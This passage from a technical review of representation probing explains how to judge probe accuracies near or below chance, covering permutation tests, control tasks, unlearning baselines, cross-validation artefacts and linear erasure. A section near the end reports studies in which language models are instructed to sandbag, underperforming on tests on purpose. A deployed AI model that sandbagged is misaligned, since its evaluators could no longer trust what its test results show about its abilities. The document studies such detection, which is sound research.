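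Combrisson and Jerbi repeated this 10,000 times for simulated data and got thresholds close to those from the binomial formula, though slightly stricter for small samples. Permutation tests make fewer assumptions but take much more computing time. Neuroscientists still use both. *From pronounced to imagined*, a study of decoding speech from brain activity, uses binomial thresholds of 58.75% for two classes with 80 items and 24.5% for five classes with 200 items. *Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task* mostly uses the formula too, and shuffles the labels only in its comparison of six mental tasks, where there were few enough combinations to rerun the whole analysis.

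The chance level from a permutation test is easy to misread as the average accuracy of guessing. Zafar, Dass and Malik (2017), in *Electroencephalogram-based decoding cognitive states using convolutional neural network*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of people looking at 260 photographs and predicted which of five categories each photograph belonged to. They give a "pure" chance level of 20% and a "permutation based" chance level of 25%, from 1,000 repetitions. Their average accuracy was 40%, well above both. The 25% is the upper end of a 95% interval for guessing, which would be right about 20% of the time on average. The binomial formula gives almost the same upper end for 260 items.

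The distinction matters when low accuracy is the goal. If a probe for five speakers scored 24% on a similar number of recordings, a researcher might report that it was "at chance" because it fell below the 25% threshold. But the best estimate of its accuracy would be four points above the 20% chance level. That result would be too weak to establish a leak, but it would hardly be evidence against one.

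Two ways of shuffling the labels can give very different chance levels when classes are unbalanced. A researcher can keep the classifier's predictions and shuffle only the test labels. For the classifier that found all 100 men and mislabelled 100 women, this gives an average accuracy of 74%, so its actual accuracy of 90% is far above chance. Or the researcher can shuffle the training labels too and train a new classifier. With no pattern to learn, the new classifier will probably predict "woman" nearly every time and score about 90%, so the original classifier's 90% would look like chance. Balanced accuracy solves the problem because its average is close to 50% under either method.

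Shuffling only the test labels is the natural choice for a discriminator that has finished training. For a new probe, training again on shuffled labels also reveals mistakes in the procedure, such as test items that appear in the training data.

### Twenty speakers and 251 speakers

A low accuracy is easy to misjudge when there are many classes, as a study of voice conversion shows. In *Multi-target Voice Conversion without Parallel Data by Adversarially Learning Disentangled Audio Representations*, Chou, Yeh and colleagues (2018) built a system that makes a recording sound as if a different person were speaking. They trained an encoder against a discriminator so that the encoder's representation would contain the words but not the speaker's identity. They then trained a new network with the discriminator's architecture to identify the speaker from the representation. Its accuracy was 0.916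 when the encoder had been trained without the discriminator and 0.451 when it had been trained against it. They concluded that the discriminator had "successfully disentangled" the speaker's characteristics from the representation.

This experiment had 20 speakers, so the chance level was about 5%, and the new network's accuracy of 45.1% was nine times that. For a two-class attribute, the same accuracy would be slightly below chance. Corrected for chance, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.42, so adversarial training eliminated a little over half of the accuracy above chance. If the speakers were equally common in the test data, the network's answers still held at least one of the 4.3 bits needed to identify a speaker. Chou and colleagues are more careful in their abstract than in their conclusion, and claim only that the system reduced the speaker information.

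A follow-up paper, *One-shot Voice Conversion by Separating Speaker and Content Representations with Instance Normalization* (Chou, Yeh and Lee, 2019), has a similar problem. It replaces adversarial training with a simpler operation, which rescales every channel of the encoder's output to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over each recording. This removes characteristics that stay the same throughout a recording, as many features of a voice do. A new classifier then identified the speaker with 0.375 accuracy, compared with 0.658 without the operation.

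The paper doesn't give a chance level or the number of speakers the classifier chose from. The researchers set aside 20 of the data set's 109 speakers for testing. Chance was about 1.1% if the classifier chose among the other 89, and 5% if it chose among the 20. In either case, an accuracy of 37.5% is at least seven times chance. The comparison shows that the operation removed some information about the speaker, but a good deal remained.

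The same accuracy can be close to chance in one study and far above it in another. *Anonymizing Speech* describes a speech recognition encoder for which adversarial training reduced speaker identification accuracy from 95.8% to 4.2%. The thesis suggests that the representation may no longer contain speaker information, because new speaker identification models could not learn from it. An accuracy of 4.2% would be just below chance with 20 speakers (5%), but more than ten times chance with 251 (about 0.4%).

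*Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR* used 251 speakers, so guessing would be right 0.4% of the time. For each representation, the paper reports how accurately speakers are identified in 502 recordings of people in the training data. It also reports the equal error rate of speaker verification for 29 people who were not used in adversarial training. Guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%, and lower rates mean weaker privacy.

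| Representation | Identification accuracy | Verification error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound features before encoding | 93.1% | 5.72% |
| Encoder without adversarial training | 46.3% | 23.07% |
| Weaker adversarial training | 6.4% | 21.97% |
| Stronger adversarial training | 2.5% | 19.56% |

Adversarial training made identification much harder but verification slightly easier. The researchers froze the encoder and trained the discriminator for five more epochs before measuring identification accuracy, so the discriminator was probably not just lagging behind the encoder. Even so, its lowest accuracy was 2.5%, about six times chance. That is about 13 of the 502 recordings, compared with about two for random guessing.

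The two measures conflict less than they seem to, because naming one of 251 people takes far more information than judging whether two recordings come from the same person. Suppose the representation revealed only which of four equally large groups a speaker belonged to. The best identification accuracy would then be 4/251, or 1.6%. For verification, an attacker could reject every pair from different groups and accept a random 80% of pairs from the same group. This would wrongly reject 20% of the genuine pairs. A quarter of the pairs from different people would fall in the same group, so the attacker would also wrongly accept 20% of the pairs from different people. An equal error rate of 20% can therefore occur with an identification accuracy below 2%.

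This calculation shows how both figures can be right, but not why verification became easier. The researchers suggest that the discriminator had not learned to verify speakers, that it was too simple, or that 251 people were too few for the result to carry over to others. Someone who saw only the fall from 46.3% to 2.5% would have misjudged how well the system protects new users.

### Random labels that a probe can memorise

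A probe can beat chance without finding the pattern a researcher has in mind. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that use a language model's representation of a word to predict its part of speech, such as noun or verb, out of 45 possible labels. A probe might recognise individual words and memorise the usual label for each, instead of finding grammatical information.

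Hewitt and Liang built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and using that label each time the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random label for each word | Selectivity |
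|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate. But the one with a hidden layer could learn random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that the representation contains grammatical information.

Unlike a permutation test, a control task gives a word the same random label every time it occurs. If each occurrence had its own random label, memorising labels would not help, and accuracy on new text would stay at chance. For the tweet experiments, the equivalent would be to assign each author a random gender and use it for all of that author's tweets. A probe that predicted these labels for new tweets by the same people would be recognising the authors. Barrett and colleagues instead addressed this problem by testing probes on authors who were not in the training data.

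The choice between these baselines depends on the purpose of the test. A linguist would discount a probe that only memorises words. But if an attacker can use a company's representation to recognise a customer and look up that customer's gender, the representation has leaked the gender of everyone in the attacker's training data. Low selectivity would not make the leak harmless, but it would suggest that the leak may not extend to people outside that data.

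Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines, but argue that control tasks are unlike real language because they give each word a fixed label. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label and predict the most common label for unfamiliar words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the idea that success on a control task depends only on the probe. Control accuracy dropped substantially when the same probes used a model with random weights, so the representation evidently affects how easily a probe can recognise words. If adversarial training lowers both real and control accuracy, selectivity, which is the difference between them, could stay the same even though the representation has lost information. Reporting both accuracies is therefore better than reporting only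 the difference. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described using the representation, and argues that this avoids having to tune the probe to make it selective.

Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success or failure from a language model's internal vectors at various positions in a text. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position, which preserves the position's success rate. The real probes had a higher AUC than the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one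 model and 0.263 for another, so their predictions relied on more than position.

The second control would suit the running example if women and men tended to review different products. A researcher could shuffle gender only among reviews of the same product. If a probe did no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, it would be predicting gender from the product alone. Gender would still have leaked, but the researcher would know to look for the cause in the product information.

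### A model that never saw the data

In machine unlearning, even a probe accuracy far above chance may be the right result, because the natural baseline is the probe's accuracy on a model retrained without the data to be forgotten.

Yong and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten balanced classes. They used several methods to make an image classifier forget aeroplanes. They then froze all but the last layer of each network and trained a new linear layer on all ten classes.

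| Model | Aeroplanes: model's own answers | Aeroplanes: new linear probe | Other classes: new linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.20% | 98.11% |
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0% | 45.14% | 98.26% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.02% | 98.08% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.18% | 23.91% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.24% | 97.37% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.68% | 97.45% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.38% | 98.10% |

A new probe trained on the retrained model's internal vectors recognised 45.14% of the aeroplanes, although the model's training data included no images labelled as aeroplanes. The model had learned to represent shapes, colours and backgrounds to distinguish the other nine classes, and some of these features also help identify aeroplanes.

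The SCRUB method's 46.02% is less than one percentage point above the retrained model's result, so it is no sign of leftover knowledge, even though it is far above the 10% one might expect from guessing among ten classes. POUR-P's result is 38 points above the retrained model's.

The accuracy for a single class also has no fixed chance level, because it is a recall. A probe that always answered "aeroplane" would score 100% on aeroplanes, so its accuracy on the other classes is needed as a check. For UNSIR that accuracy was only 23.91%, so the method had damaged the whole representation, and its probe may have identified some aeroplanes by giving that answer too often. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found higher probe accuracies for the same method, between about 61% and 85% on the forgotten classes in several experiments, with output accuracies near zero. How much of this accuracy reflects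 leftover knowledge depends on what a retrained model would score on the same data.

SCRUB's result also shows that matching the retrained model on one test is not enough. Yong and colleagues compared the models' internal vectors for aeroplanes using a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. Retrained models had an average similarity of 0.80 to one another, but SCRUB's similarity to them was only 0.52. When the researchers trained the models again on five aeroplane photographs, SCRUB recognised at least 90% of new aeroplanes within four or five epochs, while the retrained models that reached 90% took between 44 and 48. SCRUB's fast recovery is hard to interpret, however, because by then it misclassified every image from the other classes.

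For attribute removal, such as removing gender from reviews, the right baseline is chance. The retrained baseline would be much too lenient, because a model trained without gender labels can still reveal gender, as Li and colleagues' sentiment model did. An encoder would pass even if it revealed as much about the writers' gender as an ordinary sentiment model.

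## When is a below-chance score an artefact?

A below-chance score is an artefact when it comes from how a researcher divided, balanced or altered the data rather than from information about the attribute in the representation. Fresh probes are more prone to this artefact than discriminators, because researchers often train and test a probe on different parts of one small data set, and those parts can depend on each other.

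### Independent test data

If the vectors in the running example contain nothing about gender, a probe's accuracy on new balanced reviews will average 50% over repeated samples, whatever the probe learned in training.

Allefeld, Görgen and Haynes (2016), in *Valid population inference for information-based imaging*, argue that a classifier's true accuracy in brain imaging can never be below chance, because it measures an amount of information. They define true accuracy as the average over infinitely many repetitions of the experiment. In their simulation, the brain's response differed between two conditions by +8 units in one person and −5 in another, and the true accuracies were 67.7% and 61.3%. A negative difference doesn't lead to a score below 50%, because the classifier learns the direction of the difference from each person's own data.

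If measured accuracies are below chance more often than luck can explain, Allefeld and colleagues suspect that the training and test data did not come from the same distribution. This is correct when the representation carries no information about the label, but it is too strong as a general rule, because when there is information, certain patterns can make a classifier score below chance even on independent data. If a fresh probe keeps scoring below chance, the cause needs to be diagnosed before anyone interprets the result.

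### Leaving one review out

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation. They split the data into parts called folds, train a classifier on all the folds but one, and test it on the one left out. They repeat this for each fold and average the results. In leave-one-out testing, each fold is a single item.

Kohavi noticed in 1995 that leave-one-out cross-validation can produce an accuracy of 0%, as Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Same Analysis Approach*. With 500 reviews by women and 500 by men, a classifier that ignores the vectors and always gives the most common answer in its training data will be wrong all 1,000 times. When the researcher holds out a woman's review, the training data contain 499 reviews by women and 500 by men, so the classifier answers "man", and the reverse happens when the researcher holds out a man's review.

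A real probe can behave like this after successful removal. If a logistic regression can't use anything in the vectors, its predictions come only from its constant term, which depends on how common each class is in training. The AUC doesn't reveal the artefact either. The predicted probability of "woman" is 499/999 for every woman and 500/999 for every man, so pooling the scores from all folds gives an AUC of 0.

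Swapping the answers would raise the accuracy to 100%, although the classifier never used the vectors. Holding out a review makes its writer's gender less common in the training data, and this imbalance reveals the gender. An attacker who gets a new review has no such clue. A successful swap therefore does not prove that the vectors hold information unless the classifier was fixed before anyone chose the test reviews. Keeping the classes equally common in every training set removes this artefact.

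### Three points that mislead about the fourth

Some patterns lead a learner to score below chance on held-out data, which Kowalczyk named anti-learning. The simplest is exclusive-or. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, each 0 or 1, and women wrote the reviews in which exactly one number is 1. If the researcher holds out (1, 1), the training data contain (0, 0) labelled "man" and (0, 1) and (1, 0) labelled "woman". The obvious rule is that any 1 means "woman", which is wrong for (1, 1). Roadknight, Aickelin and colleagues (2013), in *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates*, point out that any three of the four possible vectors mislead a learner about the remaining one.

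In *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-Learning Datasets*, Roadknight, Rattadilok and Aickelin (2020) extended the pattern to all 256 combinations of eight binary variables. Naive Bayes, a classifier that weighs the evidence from each variable separately, scored 0% under leave-one-out testing on this data set and two others. They conclude that inverting its answers would give perfect predictions on unseen data.

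That conclusion depends on the same clue as before. Each class has 128 combinations, and each variable is 1 in exactly half of them, so no single variable helps predict the class. Holding out one combination makes each of its values slightly rarer in its own class, with 63 cases out of 127 instead of 64 out of 128. All eight variables then weakly favour the wrong class. If the researcher trained naive Bayes on all 256 combinations and drew new test items from them, the two classes would tie on every item, and inverting the answers would not improve accuracy.

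Other classifiers can go wrong on exclusive-or patterns even with independent data. In the eight-variable version, changing any one variable changes the class, so the most similar items always belong to the other class. A classifier that relies on similarity will tend to be wrong about combinations it hasn't seen. Its below-chance score then reflects real information, which is an exception to the rule that Allefeld and colleagues propose. In the 2013 study, a neural network trained on most of the 4,096 combinations in a 12-variable version reached about 90% accuracy on test data. Its accuracy fell below 50% with smaller training samples and returned towards 50% with very small ones.

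The 2013 study mainly examined real data on patients with colorectal cancer. Five methods tried to distinguish stage 2 from stage 3 tumours, and their average accuracy was between 42.8% and 46.7%, depending on how the researchers divided the data. Inverting the worst predictions gave 54.7% to 58.5%, better than any method achieved without inversion. But these figures are 100% minus the lowest scores on the same test data, and picking the lowest of several noisy scores would produce similar figures by chance. Testing the inverted classifiers on new patients would show whether the cancer data really contain an anti-learning pattern.

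### Data balanced as a whole but not in each part

A careful experimental design can also cause below-chance scores. In an example by Görgen and colleagues, a person does tasks A and B once in each of four recording runs. The order switches after the second run, so each task comes first twice. The measured brain signal depends only on trial order. It is 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second.

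| Run | Signal during task A | Signal during task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 |

Both tasks have an average signal of 15, so a t-test, which compares averages, correctly finds no difference. If we hold out run 1 and train a classifier on the other three runs, task A averages 16.7 and task B 13.3 in the training data, so the classifier associates a high signal with A. In run 1 the high signal belongs to B, so the classifier gets both answers wrong. The same happens when we hold out each of the other runs, so its accuracy is 0%.

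This mistake is easy to make when testing attribute removal. A researcher might pair each woman's review with a man's, choosing the pairs so that the woman's is longer in exactly half of them. If the vectors reveal the length of a review but nothing about gender, cross-validation that leaves out one pair at a time will push the discriminator's accuracy below 50%.

Görgen and colleagues say that adding more runs or people does not solve the problem, although many more data points per run would help. They tried choosing the order at random for each run, which gives an average accuracy of 50%, but individual experiments score 0% in three eighths of cases, 75% in half and 100% in one eighth. They also tried holding out two runs with opposite orders. This works better and gives exactly 50% every time, because the training and test data are both balanced.

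### Equal averages on all the data

Small samples can produce a weaker version of the same effect without any special design. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience*, explain that if the test items average higher than the whole sample, the training items must average lower. When two classes have almost the same average, a difference between them in the training data therefore tends to have the opposite sign in the test data. This reversal doesn't average out across folds, because it happens in each one. In a blog post about the paper, the brain-imaging researcher Jo Etzel gives an example with 12 items per class and three folds. In one fold, the classifier got only one of eight test items right.

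Erasure can make this tendency a certainty. The simplest linear erasure methods change the vectors so that women's and men's reviews have exactly the same average. If a researcher does this using all the reviews before dividing them into training and test sets, the two sets are no longer independent.

Let each class have n_train reviews in the training set and n_test in the test set. Write d_train for the difference between the women's average and the men's average in the training set, and d_test for the same difference in the test set. Equal averages over all the reviews mean that

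n_train · d_train + n_test · d_test = 0

and therefore

d_test = −(n_train / n_test) · d_train

With 80% of the reviews in the training set, the ratio of training to test reviews is 4. If women's reviews average 0.05 more than men's on some number in the vector in the training set, they must average 0.20 less in the test set. A linear probe learns from the training set that higher values suggest a woman, but the opposite is true in the test set. The formula holds for every number in the vector and for every weighted sum of them. So whatever weights the probe learns, the gap between its average scores for women and men changes sign and becomes four times as large in the test set.

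One number makes little difference. If it has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, a gap of −0.20 lowers the accuracy to about 46%. But the effect builds up over hundreds of numbers. Take 1,000 reviews with vectors of 300 independent random numbers that have nothing to do with gender. The researcher deletes the one direction in which the women's and men's averages differ, then trains a probe that assigns each review to the class with the nearer average. The expected accuracy depends on how the researcher divides the reviews:

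| Share used for training | d_test as a multiple of d_train | Probe's expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | 29% |
| 80% | −4 | 14% |
| 90% | −9 | 5% |

The accuracy would be about 50% in each row without the erasure step. After erasure, someone could swap the answers in the middle row and report that a new probe recovers gender from pure noise with 86% accuracy. On 1,000 new reviews, the same probe would score about 50%, with or without the swap.

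### A new probe that was always wrong

This artefact may explain a result in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026), which studied whether a language model's internal vectors reveal that it has memorised a text, such as a software licence. Rupa and Andy paired seven texts the model had memorised with similar texts it had not. They then trained the small model Pythia-70M so that the two kinds of text no longer differed along the direction a probe was using. Finally, they trained new probes, each on six pairs, and tested each probe on the remaining pair. In the model's last layer, the new probes' accuracy on the held-out texts was 0%.

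Rupa and Andy conclude that the training had reversed the probe's predictions without removing the information, and that correcting the sign recovers the classes in full. They rightly warn that a careless auditor would take 0% as proof of erasure. But their explanation does not fit a probe trained after the change. If the two kinds of text had simply swapped places, a new probe would have learned the new positions from the six training pairs and classified the seventh correctly. For the probe to get every held-out pair wrong, each pair has to differ in the opposite direction from the other six.

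A probe could score below chance if the two kinds of text had equal averages. The training pushed the difference between them towards zero, apparently over the same seven pairs that the researchers used to test the probes. If the remaining differences cancel out, each pair's difference is −6 times the average of the other six, so a probe trained on those six would tend to misclassify the pair left out. The result for GPT-2 Medium, a larger model, also supports this explanation. The researchers only deleted two directions calculated from the texts, without further training, yet the probe's accuracy was 6.1%. Deleting directions can equalise the averages of the two kinds of text, but it cannot make them swap places along the remaining directions.

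Rupa and Andy report the higher of a and 1 − a, where a is the accuracy. They calculate that an uninformative probe would average 65.6% on this measure with seven pairs, so they guard against chance results by comparing their scores with those from 200 random shufflings of the labels. However, the cancellation exists only for the true labels, and shuffling them after the model has changed breaks it up. Shuffled runs therefore can't reproduce the artefact, so the comparison can't rule it out. Changing the model with one set of texts and testing probes on another would rule it out.

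The training may not have removed the information. It had not constrained the vectors averaged over all the words of a text, and new probes on those vectors scored between 91.4% and 95.5% in the middle layers. Those scores are better evidence than the 0% score that a trace of the information remained.

### Old probes under new conditions

Allefeld and colleagues allow one exception to their rule. A classifier's true accuracy can be below chance if researchers train it under one set of conditions and apply it under another, because the link between the vectors and the classes may have changed. Several studies of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with what they are told, use probes this way.

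Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, gave three language models medical exam questions with four options. They trained linear and nonlinear probes to predict the correct letter from the models' internal vectors. Then they added a hint to each question, which attributed a wrong answer to a person with a certain level of medical training. When that person was a board-certified physician, one model's accuracy on questions it had answered correctly without the hint fell to 15%.

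Joswin and colleagues applied the old probes to the new vectors without retraining them. On questions where the model Gemma-2-9B had switched to the hinted answer, the probes' accuracy dropped from above 90% to about 5% in the late layers, far below the chance level of 25%. On questions where the model had not followed the hint, the probes still worked almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that the hint had "actively erased" the correct answer.

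A simpler explanation fits both results. In the late layers, a model's vector has to determine the letter the model is about to give. Without a hint, that letter is often the correct one, so a probe trained to find the correct letter may instead find the model's choice. Such a probe would be right whenever the model resisted the hint and wrong whenever it gave in. The researchers selected the questions where it gave in because the model's answer was wrong, so a very low score on them was almost guaranteed. That score doesn't show whether the correct answer is still present elsewhere in the vector.

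The nonlinear probes' failure doesn't rule out that the information merely moved, although the researchers argue that it does. Those probes also learned only from vectors without a hint, and even a flexible probe can't learn to use a location that held nothing useful during its training. One of the paper's examples also counts against complete erasure. When the researchers let Gemma reason in writing about a diabetic patient, it worked out the same correct physiology with and without the hint, then chose an option that contradicted it.

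To test for erasure, the researchers would have to train a new probe on vectors from prompts with hints and test it on other questions with hints. Its chance level would be 33.3% rather than 25%, because the hint is always wrong and a probe that detects the hinted letter can rule it out and pick at random from the other three. That information comes from the answer key the researchers used to choose the hint, so a score of 33.3% would not be evidence of what the model knows.

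Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, found the same pattern with a different kind of pressure. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 four-option questions that it could answer correctly, along with arguments for a wrong answer, mostly presented as the views of other AI models. The middle column of the table gives the share of questions for which the model's internal vector was closer to vectors typical of the suggested wrong answer than to those typical of the correct one.

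| Pressure on the model | Vector closer to the wrong answer | Accuracy of the old probe |
|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments from three unnamed sources | 10.25% | 88.5% |
| A user insisting on the wrong answer | 44.0% | 35.5% |
| Strong arguments from three named AI models | 75.75% | 18.75% |
| The same arguments shown as the model's own earlier replies | 97.75% | 1.5% |

The old probe did worse the more often the vectors moved towards the wrong answer. The two columns agree partly by construction, since both measures come from vectors recorded without pressure. Kumarappan and Mujoo describe the low scores as substitution, meaning that the probe's direction for the correct answer now points to the wrong one, which is a more careful description than erasure. They also tried to undo the change by subtracting the average effect of the pressure from the vectors. The probability of the suggested wrong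 answer fell by 32.5 percentage points, but the probability of the correct answer rose by only 10.5. The correct answer was evidently not intact beneath the wrong one, although such a crude subtraction may also have damaged it.

A change of conditions can push a score to chance as well as below it. In most of their experiments, Kumarappan and Mujoo ended the prompt with the words "The correct answer is (" and read the vector at that point. When they removed these words and applied the old classifier at the new end of the prompt, it put between 43.5% and 48.5% of the vectors closer to the wrong answer, regardless of the pressure. After they recalibrated the classifier for the new position, this share ranged from 8% to 68% in an experiment that varied how many of four AI models argued for the wrong answer.

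Sometimes the only problem is that the threshold no longer fits the data. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applied a sycophancy probe to conversations in which the user challenged an answer the model had already given, a situation new to the probe. Its accuracy was 50.8% and 50.3% on two sets of questions, but its AUC was 0.786 and 0.820. The probe still ranked the responses fairly well, so a new threshold would have brought its accuracy back above chance.

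### Tests of feigned ignorance

Forced-choice tests for feigned impairment, like the coin test described earlier, treat a score below chance as evidence of knowledge. This inference is sound because the test is designed to avoid the artefacts above. The examiner fixes the correct answers in advance and puts them in unpredictable positions, so someone who knows nothing will score at chance on average, whatever their answering habits.

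Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the same logic on language models to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Three small models answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so chance was 10%. When told to underperform, none of the models scored significantly below chance in any subject. The lowest accuracy was 15.6%.

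Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction to underperform, although they were able to avoid correct answers. When told to pick the option least likely to be correct, they scored below 10% in every subject except law, where one model scored 12%. The lowest score was 2.4%. The third model, Llama-3-8B, did underperform as instructed, but by favouring certain letters. It answered E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%.

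In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options so that the correct answers moved to different letters. Llama still preferred E. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was E and 4.3% when it was A. A model that hardly ever says A can score well below 10% on questions with the answer A even if it knows nothing, so the low score alone doesn't show that Llama was avoiding answers it knew.

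Cacioli describes below-chance performance as a marker with high specificity but low sensitivity, since even people who feign an impairment rarely score that low. The absence of such scores in three small models is therefore weak evidence that larger models could not hide what they know.

### Telling a reversal from an artefact

The most direct check is to freeze the discriminator and test it on items that were not used in any earlier step, including erasure. If training has reversed the discriminator, it will stay below chance on these items, and swapping its answers will put it above chance. If the low score came from cross-validation or from equalised averages, accuracy will move to about 50%.

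If new data are not available, the researcher can set some aside at the start. A fair test of a linear erasure method needs three separate sets: one for calculating the erasure, one for training the probe and one for testing it. Using the same reviews for the first two steps would hide leaks, because the averages in the probe's training set would be exactly equal and a linear probe would learn nothing from them, even if a difference remained in other reviews.

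Changing the size of the folds is a quick second check. More training data should normally improve a probe's accuracy, or at least not reduce it. If accuracy instead falls as the training share grows, as it does in the example with random vectors (from 29% to 14% to 5%), equalised averages are a likely cause. An exclusive-or pattern can also make scores fall as the number of folds increases, so a fall does not prove that equalised averages are the cause.

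Görgen and colleagues recommend applying the same analysis to data where the right result is known. In their example, they replaced the brain signal with the trial number, which should not have predicted the task. The accuracy was again 0%, which showed that the order of the tasks was the cause. A researcher studying reviews could do the same with the length of each review or the product it describes. The researcher should also run the whole procedure on random vectors, or with labels shuffled before the erasure step. If scores below chance appear there too, the procedure is producing them.

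When a probe is used under changed conditions, the remedy is to train a new one under those conditions. If newly trained probes still score below chance on independent data from the same distribution, the vectors do contain information, but in a pattern that leads this kind of probe to make wrong predictions. A more flexible probe, or the same one with more training data, may then score above chance.

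## How strong must the probe be, and can a mathematical guarantee replace it?

A probe must be at least as powerful as any classifier that the representation is supposed to withstand. For linear classifiers, a simple condition on the class averages can largely replace the probe, but only for the data on which the condition holds. No comparable method covers all possible classifiers, because the known guarantees depend on conditions that nobody can fully verify from a finite data set.

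### Information that a family of classifiers can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure what a representation reveals to a limited family of classifiers, which they call V. With A for the attribute and R for the representation, the *V-information* is

I_V(R → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | R)

The first term is the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier in V can reach without seeing the vector, which it does by assigning each class a probability equal to its share of the data. In the running example, women wrote half of the reviews, so this term is 1 bit. The second term is the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier in V can reach when it sees the vector. V must include classifiers that ignore the vector, so the first term minus the second is never negative.

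V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible classifier, and is usually lower if V is a smaller family. The inequality from Pimentel and colleagues uses each classifier's cross-entropy to give a lower bound on the mutual information, and V-information is the highest of these bounds across the classifiers in V.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encryption. An encrypted message determines the original text, so both have the same mutual information with the topic of the message. But a program that sorts texts by topic can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. Decryption therefore raises the V-information, although no processing can raise the mutual information.

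A limited family also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N examples differs from the true V-information by at most

4 × (complexity of V) + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

The complexity term measures how well the family can fit random noise, and B is the largest absolute value of a log-probability. If the classifiers only give probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, the second term alone is 0.36 bits for 10,000 reviews at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.01 bits would take about 13 million reviews. Real errors are usually much smaller, but the bound is too loose to certify removal on a data set of ordinary size.

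Xu and colleagues trained representations of income, credit and health data against neural networks from one family, then attacked them with networks from that family and others. Networks from the family used in training usually extracted the least information. Even a very powerful probe can therefore understate how much information remains if it resembles the discriminator too closely.

### Equal averages defeat linear probes

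Linear classifiers are the one large family for which researchers have an exact condition. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant prediction if and only if every class has the same average vector:

E[R | A = k] = E[R] for every class k

This is equivalent to every component of the vector having zero covariance with the class. The result holds for every convex loss, including cross-entropy.

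Equal averages are sufficient because replacing every vector with its class average cannot increase a linear classifier's loss, provided the loss is convex. The classifier computes its scores as a weighted sum plus a constant, so its average scores for women's reviews, for example, are the scores it would give to their average vector. By Jensen's inequality, the loss at those average scores is no higher than the average loss over the reviews. If the class averages are equal, the replacement gives every review the same vector, so the classifier makes a constant prediction with no higher loss than its original predictions.

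Equal averages are also necessary. Start with the best constant prediction, which gives each class k its share P(k) of the data. If we change the weights for class k slightly, the cross-entropy changes at a rate of

P(k) (E[R] − E[R | A = k])

Unless this is zero for every class, some small change in the weights lowers the cross-entropy, so a linear classifier beats the constant.

Many edits make the averages equal, including setting every vector to zero. Belrose and colleagues derive the edit that changes the vectors least, as measured by the mean squared distance, and call it least-squares concept erasure (LEACE):

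r′ = r − T⁺ P T (r − E[R])

T rescales the data so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated. P then picks out the directions in which the rescaled class averages differ, and T⁺ reverses the rescaling. The edit removes at most K − 1 dimensions for K classes, so erasing gender removes one dimension out of several hundred.

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, deletes the directions the probe uses, and repeats. Belrose and colleagues used INLP and LEACE to remove part-of-speech information (18 classes) from the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions and a probe still did better than guessing the most common class, whereas LEACE removed 17 dimensions. In another test, on short biographies, LEACE reduced a logistic regression's accuracy on gender to chance, while accuracy on profession fell only from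 79.3% to 77.3%.

### What a linear guarantee leaves open

Suppose each review's vector has two numbers that follow the exclusive-or pattern described earlier. Half of the women's reviews are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while the men's are split evenly between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would leave the vectors unchanged. The V-information for linear classifiers is 0 bits, but the mutual information is 1 bit, because the product of the two numbers is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. A small neural network can learn this rule and identify everyone's gender. Two concentric rings, one for each gender, would also give 0 bits of linear V-information and 1 bit of mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information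 but low usable information.

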